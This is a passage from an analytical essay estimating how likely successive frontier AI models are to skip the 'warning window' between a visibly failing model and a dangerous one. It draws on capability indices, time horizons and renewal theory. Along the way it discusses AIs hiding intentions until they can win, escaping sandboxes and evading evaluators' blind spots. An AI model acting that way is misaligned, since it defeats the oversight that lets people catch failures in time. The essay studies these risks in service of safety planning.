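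Revisions to Epoch AI's index have changed the gaps between models and sometimes their order. In an older edition, o3-pro was 2.0 points ahead of o3, while in the newer one it is only 0.45 ahead. The older edition also put GPT-5.2 about two points below Gemini 3 Pro, and the newer one puts it slightly above. Claude Fable 5 went from 0.3 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro in one mid-2026 edition to 0.8 ahead in September. That change made it a record-setter and raised the number of new records in the twelve months to June 2026 from seven to eight, although no model had changed.

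The disagreement is even bigger between two versions of another general index. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 53 on its Intelligence Index, tied for first place and 6 points above its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On an earlier version of the index, cited in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra was in fourth place with 61.2, and Sol scored 60.9. The two versions use different tests and scales, so the 6-point and 0.3-point gaps can't be compared directly. But the change in ranking shows that the choice of tests can determine whether a new flagship looks like a clear advance or a very small one.

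Averages over many steps are much more reliable, because only the errors in the first and last scores affect the total distance. Treating those two errors as independent gives an average of 2.15 points, plus or minus about 0.35. The number of steps is less certain, because it depends on whether near-ties count as records, and counting them lowers the average. If a model has to beat the last counted record by at least one point, o3-pro, GPT-5 Pro and Fable 5 drop out, leaving nine steps with an average of 2.8 points. Any calculation of how likely a skip is should therefore use several values of J.

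### Time horizons for successive models

METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has a model attempt the same tasks. The model tends to succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and METR fits a curve to find the task length, measured in human time, at which the model succeeds half the time. This length is the model's 50% *time horizon*.

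METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gave GPT-4 a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 60 minutes, GPT-5 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 320 minutes. In March 2026 METR corrected its modelling, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The corrected figures are 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, which was released 73 days later. Opus 4.6's horizon is about 2.5 times as long, an increase of 1.3 doublings.

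When Epoch AI launched the ECI, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, an average record step of 2.15 points makes the horizon about a third longer. The conversion is approximate. The step from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 was 5.0 points, and the horizon somewhat more than doubled. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 have nearly the same ECI score, yet in METR's January table Opus 4.5's horizon was about 50% longer.

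How large the step to Opus 4.6 looks also depends on the units. It added 426 minutes to the time horizon, more than all earlier AI progress combined. But each doubling of the horizon corresponds to solving about 6% more of METR's tasks, so the same step amounts to solving roughly 8% more of them. No measurement can settle which description is closer to the true gain in capability.

METR's current tasks are also too easy to measure the newest models reliably. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and it considers values above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks. The step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was therefore at least a factor of 1.3, but METR could not establish an upper limit.

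### How an even step becomes a leap on one task

The S-shaped curve behind the ECI explains much of this. On a made-up benchmark with a difficulty of 155 and a slope of 0.6 per point, models with ECI scores of 150, 152.5, 155, 157.5 and 160 would score about 5%, 18%, 50%, 82% and 95%. Each step is 2.5 ECI points, but the two middle steps raise the benchmark score by about 32 percentage points each, while the first and last raise it by about 13 each.

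Scores on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, have risen quickly. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier and that Fable 5, about six months newer, scored 88%. Epoch AI corrected the problem set in June 2026, so the two scores may not be for the same problems. GPT-5.5 scored about 75%. The gap between it and Fable 5 is 13 percentage points on this test, compared with 3.8 points on the general index.

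ARC-AGI-3 shows even faster change. The test, run by the ARC Prize foundation, puts a model in unfamiliar interactive environments. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, explains that it measures whether the model finishes and how few actions it needs compared with people. The best frontier score was 0.5% when the test was released in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% six weeks later, on 3 September. On the ECI, Astra is about 5.4 points above Opus 5, which is a large step but far from a doubling of ability.

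Astra's score also depended heavily on its harness. It scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, and 99.9% on the same day on a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. That difference of 37 percentage points is larger than the 33 that separate Astra from Opus 5. Only the standard result gives a fair comparison between the two models, but the higher score is still informative about danger, because someone who wants to use a model's full abilities will choose the harness that works best.

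Progress on other tasks was much smaller. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models are about 6 points apart on the ECI. Astra was also nearly twice as fast, taking roughly 40 minutes per task instead of 75, which a score based only on success would not reflect.

Another reason for leaps is that small gains in reliability can compound over a task with many steps. If an attack has 32 steps and an AI gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the whole attack about 3% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds 19% of the time, and at 98% it succeeds 52% of the time. These gains would barely show on a test of single steps.

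The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models on a simulated computer network attack that has 32 steps. Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview, Anthropic's next big advance, completed all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts. Real steps differ in difficulty, and an AI can get stuck on the same one every time, so the arithmetic above only roughly describes what happened. The success rate is also uncertain because there were only ten attempts, which give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%.

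The partial results gave some warning, since an AI that regularly gets halfway through an attack may not be far from finishing one. Evaluators who recorded only completed attacks would have had much less reason to expect what Mythos Preview did. If the danger level depends on an AI completing a long chain of actions like this, an ordinary step on the ECI could cross the whole warning window.

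## Whether a much larger step is likely

None of the twelve record steps between September 2024 and June 2026 was larger than about 6 ECI points, but twelve steps are too few to rule out an occasional step of 15 or 20. Even if one step in ten were that large, there would be about a 28% chance of seeing none in twelve. Anyone who expects steps to stay moderate therefore needs other evidence, most of which comes from the history of technology and from studies of how AI abilities grow with computation.

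### Google DeepMind's assumption of continuity

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's plan to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. The plan relies on an assumption called approximate continuity, which is that general AI capabilities rise fairly smoothly and predictably with computation, research effort and data, without large jumps relative to those inputs. The plan does not assume the same about progress over calendar time.

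If the assumption holds, developers can test their safety methods on today's systems and discover mistakes as capabilities grow. They can also prepare for what the next few increases in scale might bring, for example by strengthening the isolated environments in which they run models before any model can copy itself out of them. If the assumption fails, developers need wider safety margins, and at some point protecting against every possible surprise becomes too expensive.

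Shah and colleagues' approach can tolerate some surprises, but a model must not go from being completely unable to do a task to doing it reliably in a single jump. Surprises must also be rare enough that developers can deal with each one. Finally, a sudden gain must be confined to a narrow ability, so that the model's other weaknesses still keep it from carrying out a harmful plan.

The limit on step size matters most for warnings. If no model goes straight from hopeless to reliable at a dangerous task, a model that succeeds only sometimes, say three times in ten, has to come in between, and somebody may notice its failures. This helps only if that model tries the task, which the mutiny argument gives reason to doubt, and if failing has consequences for it. An AI that can try ten times unnoticed, with an independent 30% chance each time, succeeds at least once about 97% of the time.

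Four claims support the assumption. Large jumps are rare in technologies that many people are working to improve. Broad measures of AI capability have not jumped so far. Sudden gains on narrow tasks are infrequent, and almost never take performance from chance to above 90% in a single increase in scale. The specific arguments that future AI will jump are unconvincing.

### How often other technologies have jumped

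The claim about technology in general rests mainly on AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated substantially in April 2020. The researchers looked for technologies that might have advanced abruptly, gathered historical data on their performance, and compared each new data point with the trend up to then. They measured the size of a jump as the number of years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate, minus the years it actually took. For example, suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. An invention that takes it to 800 today delivers 100 years of progress in five, a 95-year discontinuity.

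AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it is at least ten years and large if it is at least a hundred. It is robust if a researcher judged that it clearly broke from a well-established trend. The totals depend on whether one counts events, jumps in particular measures, or trends with at least one jump:

| What AI Impacts counted | Substantial | Large | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|
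| Events | 63 | 29 | 10 |
| Discontinuities in particular measures | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 12 |

One event can cause several discontinuities. The first non-stop transatlantic flight, for instance, broke the trends for both passengers and military payloads. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports the same investigation by event. Of the 63 events in the table, ten caused large robust discontinuities, five caused robust ones of ten to a hundred years, and 48 departed from trends too unclear for the departure to be remarkable.

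The ten large robust events include the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first nuclear weapons and the *Great Eastern*, a ship about five times as heavy as any before it. The researchers were looking for such jumps. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they started from about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, some of them submitted in response to a bounty. The share of trends with a large robust jump, 32%, is therefore a loose upper bound for technology in general. Even so, Grace concluded that discontinuities were more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

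These counts are difficult to turn into a probability for AI. On average, a trend had 0.001 large robust discontinuities a year, and 1.4% of new data points were such discontinuities. The first rate implies an average of about one every thousand years for AI. AI sets seven or eight records a year on the ECI, so the second rate implies about one every ten years. The rates differ so much because many of the historical trends run for centuries with few data points, and neither rate was meant as a forecast for AI.

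Shah and colleagues give a reason to expect fewer jumps in AI than in this sample. When thousands of people work on a goal, they split into many lines of research. If progress needs all the lines, a breakthrough in one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If the lines can replace one another, their separate gains tend to average out. AI Impacts' data fit this reasoning fairly well. Sixteen trends in product features, such as ship size, had 73 substantial discontinuities in total, while six trends closer to a product's purpose had only two, neither of them large. The two AI trends, chess programs and image recognition, had none.

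But Grace listed whether effort makes jumps rarer as a question still to be checked, and nuclear weapons don't fit the idea well. The Manhattan Project cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars, yet it increased the energy released per weight of explosive by about seven thousand years' worth of progress at the earlier rate.

A larger problem with using these base rates here is that AI Impacts set its thresholds far too high to detect the steps that matter for a warning window. The ECI record has been rising by about 14 points a year, so ten years of progress would be 140 points, more than three times the whole rise from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-6 Astra. A step of 14 points could skip any window narrower than that, yet it would be only one year of progress and wouldn't appear in the table. The method also subtracts the time since the last data point, so a large step after a long wait doesn't count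 as a discontinuity if it only returns to the trend. The historical record is good evidence against a leap from today's chatbots to superintelligence, but it provides very little evidence about a step of 10 or 15 points.

Reasoning models show how much the two standards differ. The first two raised the ECI record by 12.7 points in six months, while models without reasoning were gaining about 6 points a year. By AI Impacts' method, that gain put progress only about 1.6 years ahead of the trend.

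AI progress stayed faster after reasoning models arrived, which fits another of Grace's findings. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace called this a quick observation that needed checking. Still, an unusually large step may be a sign that more fast progress is coming, and that the next steps will also leave less room for warnings.

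### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have debated jumps within AI mostly under the name "emergent abilities". In 2022 Wei and colleagues used the term for abilities that large models have and small ones lack, and that nobody could predict by extrapolating from the small ones. As models grow, their scores on tasks that need these abilities stay at the level of guessing, then rise sharply. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning, specialised coding and translation from a few examples as emergent abilities.

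Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that these jumps might be a mirage caused by how researchers score the tasks. Most of the possible jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, were measured by multiple-choice accuracy or exact match, which gives no credit for a nearly right answer. A model's chance of getting each word right can rise steadily while its chance of getting the whole answer right stays near zero and then climbs, much like the 32-step attack described earlier. Scores that give partial credit, such as the number of edits needed to correct an answer, improved more smoothly.

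In 2024, Ruan and colleagues found another reason abilities can seem to appear suddenly. When researchers test only five models spread over a huge range of computation, a smooth rise can look like a sudden jump because none of the models falls where the rise happens. With data from many families of models, Ruan and colleagues could accurately predict abilities that Wei and colleagues had classed as emergent.

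This explanation should reassure researchers more than the public. Researchers can train extra models between the existing ones to see the gradual change, but developers may leave the same gap between the models they release.

The argument about scoring also has limits. A nearly correct attack on a computer network usually fails, so an all-or-nothing score may be the right one for danger. Shah and colleagues say similarly of their own case that people often care about the all-or-nothing score, and that researchers may find the smooth one only after they have seen the jump. Some tasks, such as writing working code, have no obvious smoother score.

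The most useful evidence for warnings is therefore the size of the jumps on the original scores. Shah and colleagues found that the jumps did not exceed 50 percentage points on most tasks where researchers had reported emergence. They found only a few dramatic jumps, including GPT-3's on a set of arithmetic word problems and GPT-4's on Hindsight Neglect, a task that researchers had chosen because language models did badly on it. In both cases, the training computation had increased about tenfold or more.

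### Predicting what the next model can do

Averages over many tasks are easier to predict than single tasks. Shah and colleagues cite Gadre and colleagues, who predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computation that went into the model. Owen's predictions of broad benchmark scores were less precise, off by up to 20 percentage points when extrapolating to ten times the computation.

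*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalyzed data from Gadre and colleagues, looking at 46 tasks one at a time. Only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as the models got better at predicting text. On the other 28, scores were noisy, showed no trend, fell, changed direction, or stayed flat and then rose steeply. Only this last pattern resembles a sudden new ability, so the result doesn't mean that 61% of abilities appear without warning.

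The patterns were also fragile. On a test of common-sense questions, scores followed a clean trend in one study and an irregular one in another, although both used models trained on the same text. Lourie and colleagues conclude that researchers have to check each task before trusting a forecast, but say better techniques may make forecasts more reliable. Many of the models they studied were tiny by today's standards (one of the two sets had at most a billion parameters), so the percentages may not apply to frontier models.

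Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, got more encouraging results by estimating how high finished models can score with a given amount of pretraining computation, rather than predicting the score of one model. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve meant to lie above 98% of the models released in one period, then checked what share of the next period's models fell below it. On four benchmarks, that share was within two percentage points of 98%. Newer models kept exceeding the curve fitted to older ones on hard mathematics and, to a lesser extent, on following instructions.

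This is good evidence that a known amount of computation usually brings a familiar range of abilities. It is weaker evidence about skips. The curve leaves out the top 2% of models, and a model that jumps over a warning window would probably be an outlier. Zhang and colleagues also tested the forecasts only at levels of computation that earlier models had covered, so they didn't test what happens when a new model uses far more. They also note that a new training method could raise the whole curve, as seems to have happened in mathematics.

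Two broader reviews from 2026 agree that overall progress is steady and that particular abilities are harder to foresee. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* calls the trend "steady rather than sudden", but warns that abilities absent in one generation have appeared in the next, so people should retest each new model for abilities that earlier ones lacked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of adding large numbers, where models improved sharply once users prompted them to work step by step, rather than gradually as the models grew. According to the report, researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are and can't yet tell whether new methods will make them easier to forecast.

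The addition example also shows that a jump can happen without a new model. Shah and colleagues especially worry about this case. A developer chooses when to deploy its own techniques for getting more out of a model, but if outsiders discover one that works through ordinary access, every user of a released model could suddenly have abilities that nobody tested. Most studies of emergence keep the surrounding software fixed, so they would miss such a jump.

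### Arguments for a large step

A new training method is the most straightforward source of a large step. Shah and colleagues expect that a new method would improve smoothly with computation once it existed. They think it could start well above the old method's level, but consider this unlikely. Reasoning models are the best recent test, and their gains came in two steps, each about three times the average size, rather than in a single 20-point step.

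*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) puts even more weight on new methods. It treats base models and reasoning as separate S-shaped curves and predicts that progress will level off soon without another breakthrough as important as reasoning. Its model fits past data better than METR's exponential trend, but it also has more parameters, which makes a good fit easier. Progress had not levelled off by September 2026, when the ECI record reached 167, up from 156 in February. But if progress does depend on occasional breakthroughs, averages from the years between them understate the largest steps.

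In an online discussion of takeoff, one forum participant gave about a 10% chance to an algorithmic breakthrough that, within a month, takes AI from well below "very powerful" to that level. They gave about 40%, with a lot of uncertainty, to very powerful AI arriving less than a year after a shift in methods that makes progress much faster, perhaps only briefly. These are guesses, but the distinction between the two scenarios is useful. The 10% scenario could easily skip the warning window. In the 40% scenario, AI passes through every level quickly, and whether anyone gets a warning depends on whether new models also arrive more quickly.

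Another argument for a jump is that many tasks may become possible together once some ability crosses a threshold. For example, an AI whose reasoning becomes unreliable after an hour can't finish any project that takes a day, however good each hour of work is. Shah and colleagues find this the most convincing argument for a jump, but reply that many other technologies have thresholds and few of them have jumped. They also point out that step-by-step prompting only helps above a certain scale, yet average performance with it rises smoothly as models grow.

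The transatlantic flight of 1919 shows how a threshold can still cause a very large jump. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further for sixteen years, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the ocean until a plane could fly the whole distance. The first to do so crossed at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Grace calculates that if the Wright brothers' 1903 plane could have crossed at its top speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. Most of the jump came from progress made while planes still couldn't make the crossing.

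Removing a bottleneck in AI could have the same effect. Suppose a model already writes excellent attack software and understands people well, but loses track of long plans. A modest gain in planning would then make all its other abilities usable at once. This complicates the condition that surprises must not be too general, because even a narrow gain can be dangerous if it supplies the last missing ability. One remedy is to measure the separate abilities that a takeover would need, even while no model can combine them, just as anyone following the range of aeroplanes could have seen the ocean record coming.

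Yudkowsky's arguments are mostly about compounding. Shah and colleagues summarise five factors from his 2008 work: cascades, in which one advance opens the way to others; cycles, in which this repeats; insight; recursion, in which AI improves the process that produces AI; and unknown unknowns. They agree that all five will matter and that cycles and recursion could cause drastic acceleration over time, but disagree that the factors will cause jumps relative to the inputs. I. J. Good made a related argument in 1959. He suggested that a mechanical brain might not be really useful until it was close to a critical size, and that there would then be very little time between having no very good machine and having a great many.

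AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* examines several arguments that a large jump is likely. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI with roughly human abilities across the board. One argument is that intelligence may rest on a single simple algorithm, so finding it would bring most of the gain at once. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things without causing a jump. Another argument is that the human brain differs little from a chimpanzee's, yet humans achieve vastly more. AI Impacts replies that evolution wasn't selecting for what humans are now good at, so a designer who aimed for those abilities would probably have found intermediate versions. Humans may also owe their success more to language and shared knowledge than to individual intelligence.

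AI can also be copied, so a developer with one very capable system can soon run thousands, which looks like a jump in the world's total intelligence. AI Impacts points out that all software can be copied, and that each new program normally replaces one that was only slightly worse. Copying therefore makes an existing jump bigger but doesn't cause one. AI Impacts finds none of the arguments for a large jump convincing, but says many thinkers disagree and treats the question as open.

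### Smooth progress with uneven releases

Much of this dispute is about whether capability rises smoothly with computation and research. But how much warning a failure gives depends on how much capability rises from one model to the next. Even if both sides agreed that capability rises smoothly, they could expect very different increases between models, because a developer can use ten times as much computation for one release as for the last.

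Shah and colleagues cite estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year, and that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result about every eight months. By a rough calculation, effective computation therefore grows about 11-fold a year (4 × 2^(12/8) ≈ 11.3), or about 1.4-fold in the average 53 days between record-setting models. A tenfold increase in one release would equal more than eleven months of ordinary growth. That is about 13 ECI points at the recent rate of progress, or about 6 at the slower rate for models without reasoning. The lower figure may be the better guide, because much of the recent gain came from new kinds of training rather than larger runs. Either step would be several times the 2.15-point average, without any break in the underlying law.

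Shah and colleagues say that tenfold increases in computation are "rare though not unheard of". They are rare partly because of cost. Spending on frontier training runs has grown about 2.4-fold a year, so buying ten times the computation at once would require a budget that the trend would take more than two and a half years to reach. But a developer could also reach a tenfold increase by waiting about twenty months between models, if computation grows fourfold a year. OpenAI reportedly went fourteen months between base models, long enough for a fivefold increase on trend, yet GPT-5.5 brought only an average step. Outsiders don't know how much computation OpenAI used, so this case gives only limited reassurance.

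Research effort could rise even more abruptly than computation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the two main expectations. One is that AI will speed up AI research slightly, then modestly, and only later dramatically. The other is that automated research could compress years of progress into months or weeks.

One simple model shows what the speed depends on. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips c, and A stands for how efficient AI software is, then

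dA/dt = θ × c^λ × A^(λ − β + 1).

Here θ is a constant, λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra research effort, and β measures how much harder progress gets as the easy ideas run out. If λ/β is above 1, each improvement in the model speeds up the next by enough for growth to accelerate without limit. Shah and colleagues report an estimate of 0.83 for chess programs, with a standard error of 0.15. In several other fields the typical estimate was above 1, but not by a statistically significant amount. The model leaves out the computation that experiments need, which makes its predicted growth too fast, but it also assumes that nobody adds chips, which makes the growth too slow.

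Shah and colleagues say their assumption would still hold under such an acceleration, because capability would still rise in line with research effort. But a visible failure might no longer give enough warning. If progress became ten times faster and new models still set records every 53 days, the average step would be about 20 points. DeepMind proposes having AI do more of the safety work, so that preparation speeds up too. That would help people respond faster to a failure, but it wouldn't put more models between the failure and danger. To do that, developers would have to pause training after smaller increases in computation and test the model each time.

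## Calculating how many generations fit and how often all of them miss

If the warning window is 5 ECI points wide and future steps resemble the twelve between September 2024 and June 2026, about 2.3 record-setting models should land inside it, and the chance that none does (a skip) is about 4%. If the window is only 2 points wide, the expected number falls to 0.9 and the chance of a skip rises to 28%. These figures, and the other counts and skip chances below, are original calculations from Epoch AI's published model scores.

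### From steps to a skip chance

The calculation represents capability as a straight line, with a point at the score of each record-setting model. The gaps between neighbouring points are the steps, J. The warning window is a band of width W somewhere on the line. Nobody knows where, so the calculation treats every position as equally likely.

A model lands in the band if the band's lower edge is no more than W points below it. Each model therefore accounts for W points' worth of possible positions. There is one model for every E[J] points of the line, where E[J] means the average step, so

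expected number of models in the window = W / E[J].

A skip happens when the whole band fits between two neighbouring models. For example, a 5-point band fits inside a 6-point step only if its lower edge is in the first point of that step. If it starts any higher, its upper end reaches the next model. The room for a skip in each step is therefore J − W if the step is wider than the window, and zero otherwise, which is written max(J − W, 0). Adding up this room over all the steps and dividing by their total length gives the share of positions in which every model misses:

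chance of a skip = E[max(J − W, 0)] / E[J].

Both formulas are standard results in renewal theory, the branch of probability that deals with events separated by random gaps. The usual example is a machine part replaced each time it fails. Mitov and Zazanis show in *Renewal processes* that if parts last m hours on average and the process has been running for a long time, the expected number of replacements in any period of h hours is h/m. Here, capability corresponds to time and new models correspond to replacements.

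They also give the distribution of the remaining life of the part in use. If F(y) is the share of parts that last no longer than y, the chance that the current part lasts at least W more hours is

(1/m) × ∫ (1 − F(y)) dy, from y = W to infinity.

This is another way to write the chance of a skip, because the integral equals E[max(J − W, 0)]. A theorem in LibreTexts' *Renewal reward processes ensemble averages* gives the same formula. If each interval brings some reward, the long-run average reward is the expected reward per interval divided by the expected interval length. Here, each step is an interval, and the room for a skip is its reward.

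Two special cases are useful for comparison. If all steps are equal, the chance of a skip is

max(0, 1 − W/J),

so a skip is impossible once the window is at least as wide as a step. In the other case, steps follow an exponential distribution, with many small steps and a few large ones. This is the pattern that would appear if models landed on the scale at random, with no tendency to keep apart. The share of steps larger than W is then exp(−W/E[J]). Exponential steps also have no memory, which means that those larger than W exceed it by E[J] on average. Multiplying the two and dividing by E[J] gives a skip chance of

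exp(−W/E[J]).

This never reaches zero, however wide the window is.

### Results for the twelve ECI steps

The twelve steps from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 total 25.84 points, an average of 2.15. Only one of them, the 6.03 points from o1-mini to o1, is wider than a 5-point window. It exceeds the window by 1.03 points, so if the window is equally likely to start anywhere in the 25.84 points, it contains no model 4.0% of the time (1.03/25.84). Seven steps are wider than a 2-point window, by a total of 7.22 points, so a 2-point window contains no model 28% of the time.

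The steps between Anthropic's models are larger, averaging 3.3 points, so they more often skip the range between a visible failure and danger. This is the relevant series if only Anthropic's models can develop a particular fault, or if the company learns only from its own models.

| Window width W | Expected models, all developers | Skip chance, equal steps | Skip chance, actual steps | Skip chance, exponential steps | Expected models, Anthropic only | Skip chance, Anthropic only |
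|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.5 | 54% | 59% | 63% | 0.3 | 70% |
| 2 points | 0.9 | 7% | 28% | 40% | 0.6 | 46% |
| 3 points | 1.4 | 0% | 12% | 25% | 0.9 | 28% |
| 5 points | 2.3 | 0% | 4% | 10% | 1.5 | 7% |
| 10 points | 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 3.1 | 0% |

The equal and exponential columns use the 2.15-point average for all developers. The two columns of actual steps show zeros for 10-point windows because neither series contains a step that large. A future step could still skip such a window, but the formula can't account for that.

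A 5-point window contains 2.3 models on average, but the number varies a lot with where the window falls. If it slides along the actual series, with GPT-6 Astra as the next record after Fable 5, it contains no model in 4% of positions, one in 11%, two in 40% and three or more in 45%. Two or three models is the most likely outcome, but there is about a 15% chance of at most one, and with only one model, nobody can test whether a fix still works on its successor.

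### Why uneven steps make skips more likely

The average step determines the expected number of models in the window, but not the chance of a skip. Suppose W is 2. If every step is 2 points, every window contains one model. If the steps alternate between 1 and 3 points, the window still contains one model on average, but it contains none in a quarter of its possible positions and two in another quarter.

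The same thing happens with the real steps, though less neatly. With a 2-point window, the chance of a skip would be 7% if every step were 2.15 points, but it is 28% with the actual steps. A developer that released several moderate improvements instead of a few tiny ones and one large one could therefore make skips less likely without slowing down.

Uneven steps also mean that the step that matters most is probably larger than average. Consider any fixed level of capability, such as the danger level. A large step covers more of the line than a small one, so it is more likely to be the one that crosses that level. The average size of the crossing step is

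E[J²] / E[J].

For the twelve steps, the crossing step averages about 3.2 points, compared with an ordinary average of 2.2. The step to o1 is one of the twelve, but it covers 23% of the range, so it would be the crossing step for 23% of levels. For Anthropic's models alone, the two averages are 4.4 and 3.3 points.

Mitov and Zazanis call this the renewal paradox. Somebody who inspects a machine at a random moment will probably find a part with a longer life than average, because long-lived parts are in use for more of the time. They write the average life of that part as m + σ²/m, where m and σ² are the mean and variance of the lives of all parts. This equals E[J²]/E[J]. The excess over the mean comes entirely from variation, so if all steps were equal, the crossing step would be no larger than any other.

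In the long run, a fixed level is equally likely to be anywhere within the step that crosses it, so the first model to cross the lower edge of the window lands an average of half a crossing step, or about 1.6 points, above that edge. Even if that model fails visibly on its first day, it is typically already about a third of the way through a 5-point window. Measuring the window from the first failing model would therefore place its lower edge too high.

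### Warnings that come too late

A failure in the window only helps if people can respond before a model arrives at the danger level. Responding includes noticing the failure, finding out what caused it, deciding what to do and doing it. Let k be the time this takes, measured in release intervals. If models arrive at even intervals and k is 1 or less, a failure in the last model in the window still comes early enough to stop the next one. Each further interval, or part of one, costs one model. With n models in the window, the number of useful ones is

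n − (⌈k⌉ − 1), or zero if this is negative,

where ⌈k⌉ is k rounded up to a whole number.

Records have recently come 53 days apart on average, so a response that takes two months uses up one model. Windows containing only one model then give no useful warning, which raises the chance of having none in a 5-point window from 4% to about 15%. That chance is 55% if the response takes four months and uses up two models, and above 90% if it takes six months and uses up three. In a 2-point window, even a two-month response leaves no useful warning almost 80% of the time.

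So the speed of the response can matter far more than the chance that models skip the window. With the recent steps, a 5-point window would almost always contain a model, but an institution that needed half a year to act would almost never benefit.

However, models aren't released at even intervals. The twelve gaps between records ranged from 16 to 104 days. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 came out on the 9th and GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th, according to TecAdmin. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that these two models top the ECI. If the first had failed visibly and the second had been at the danger level, people would have had eight days to respond.

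The calculation also assumes that development continues at its usual pace while people investigate a failure. A developer that pauses as soon as it sees a failure lengthens the interval before its own next model, which keeps its warnings useful, but it can't delay its competitors' models.

### Failures that nobody notices

A misbehaving model in the window provides a warning only if somebody detects the misbehaviour. Let p be the chance of detecting it in any one model. If detection in each model is independent of the others, the chance of at least one detection among n models is

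1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p at 50%, the chance of at least one detection is 50% for one model, 75% for two and 87.5% for three. Averaged over the actual positions of a 5-point window, it is about 75%. Using the average of 2.3 models would give 80%, which is too high because the number of models varies, and having none or one in a window lowers the chance more than having four raises it.

With exponential steps, the chance that nobody detects anything is simply exp(−pW/E[J]), so missing half the failures has the same effect as halving the width of the window. For a 5-point window, the chance is 31% when p is 50% and 10% when every failure is detected.

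The formula with n fails if evaluators have the same blind spot for successive models. Suppose they use the same tests on every model, and the tests cannot detect a certain kind of deception. They will then miss it in every model for the same reason. If the blind spot is completely shared and p is 50%, they either catch the problem in the first model or never catch it, so the chance of missing it in every model stays at 50% however many models there are.

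Most real cases are probably somewhere in between. Let c be the chance of a shared blind spot that hides the failure in every model, and q the chance of detection in each model if there is no such blind spot. The chance of at least one detection is then

(1 − c) × (1 − (1 − q)^n).

If c is 30% and q is about 71%, the chance of detection in a single model is still 50%. But three models give only 68% instead of 87.5%, and even a hundred can't give more than 70%. Beyond the first few models, another team with different methods helps more than another model, because it can reduce c.

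Developers repeat similar tests from one model to the next. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, describes Anthropic's tests of whether its newest model could help experts with dangerous biology. Graders estimated that reproducing the experts' submissions without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found the same kind of poor judgment as in previous models. thezvi accepts that this model probably didn't cross the line, but he expects a sudden change with some later model and isn't convinced that the method would catch it in advance. These tests concern misuse by people rather than misbehaviour by an AI, but the same problem arises whenever a developer relies on one method for every generation.

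Models with the same base or similar training may also hide a fault in the same way. When one developer sets most of the records, the number of models therefore overstates the number of independent chances to notice it.

### How the unknown width affects the result

Nobody has measured W, the width of the window, and it matters more than anything else in the calculation. To keep the chance of a skip below 5%, the window would have to be 4.7 points wide for the actual steps, 5.7 for Anthropic's alone and 6.5 for exponential steps. METR's time horizon doubles roughly every 5 points, so the window has to span about one doubling. For example, if AI first misbehaves visibly when it can do tasks that take a person a day, it must not become impossible to contain until it can do tasks that take about two days. This seems a modest requirement, but the window could be narrower if AIs hide their intentions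 until they can win, as some argue they will.

Another way is to average over the possible widths. If every width from 0 to 10 points is equally likely, the average chance of a skip is about 16%, four times the figure for a 5-point window. The narrow windows are responsible for nearly all of it. As long as the range of possible widths starts at zero and extends past the largest step, the average is

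E[J²] / (2 × E[J] × the largest possible width).

Doubling the range to 20 points therefore halves the result to 8%. The range is arbitrary, but the example shows why someone whose best guess is 5 points shouldn't simply adopt the 4%.

The position of the window may not be random either. A new training method can bring both a large step and a new kind of misbehaviour. If windows tend to open where steps are largest, the formula underestimates the chance of a skip. It overestimates the chance if developers take smaller steps when they think danger is near.

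### Why twelve steps are too few

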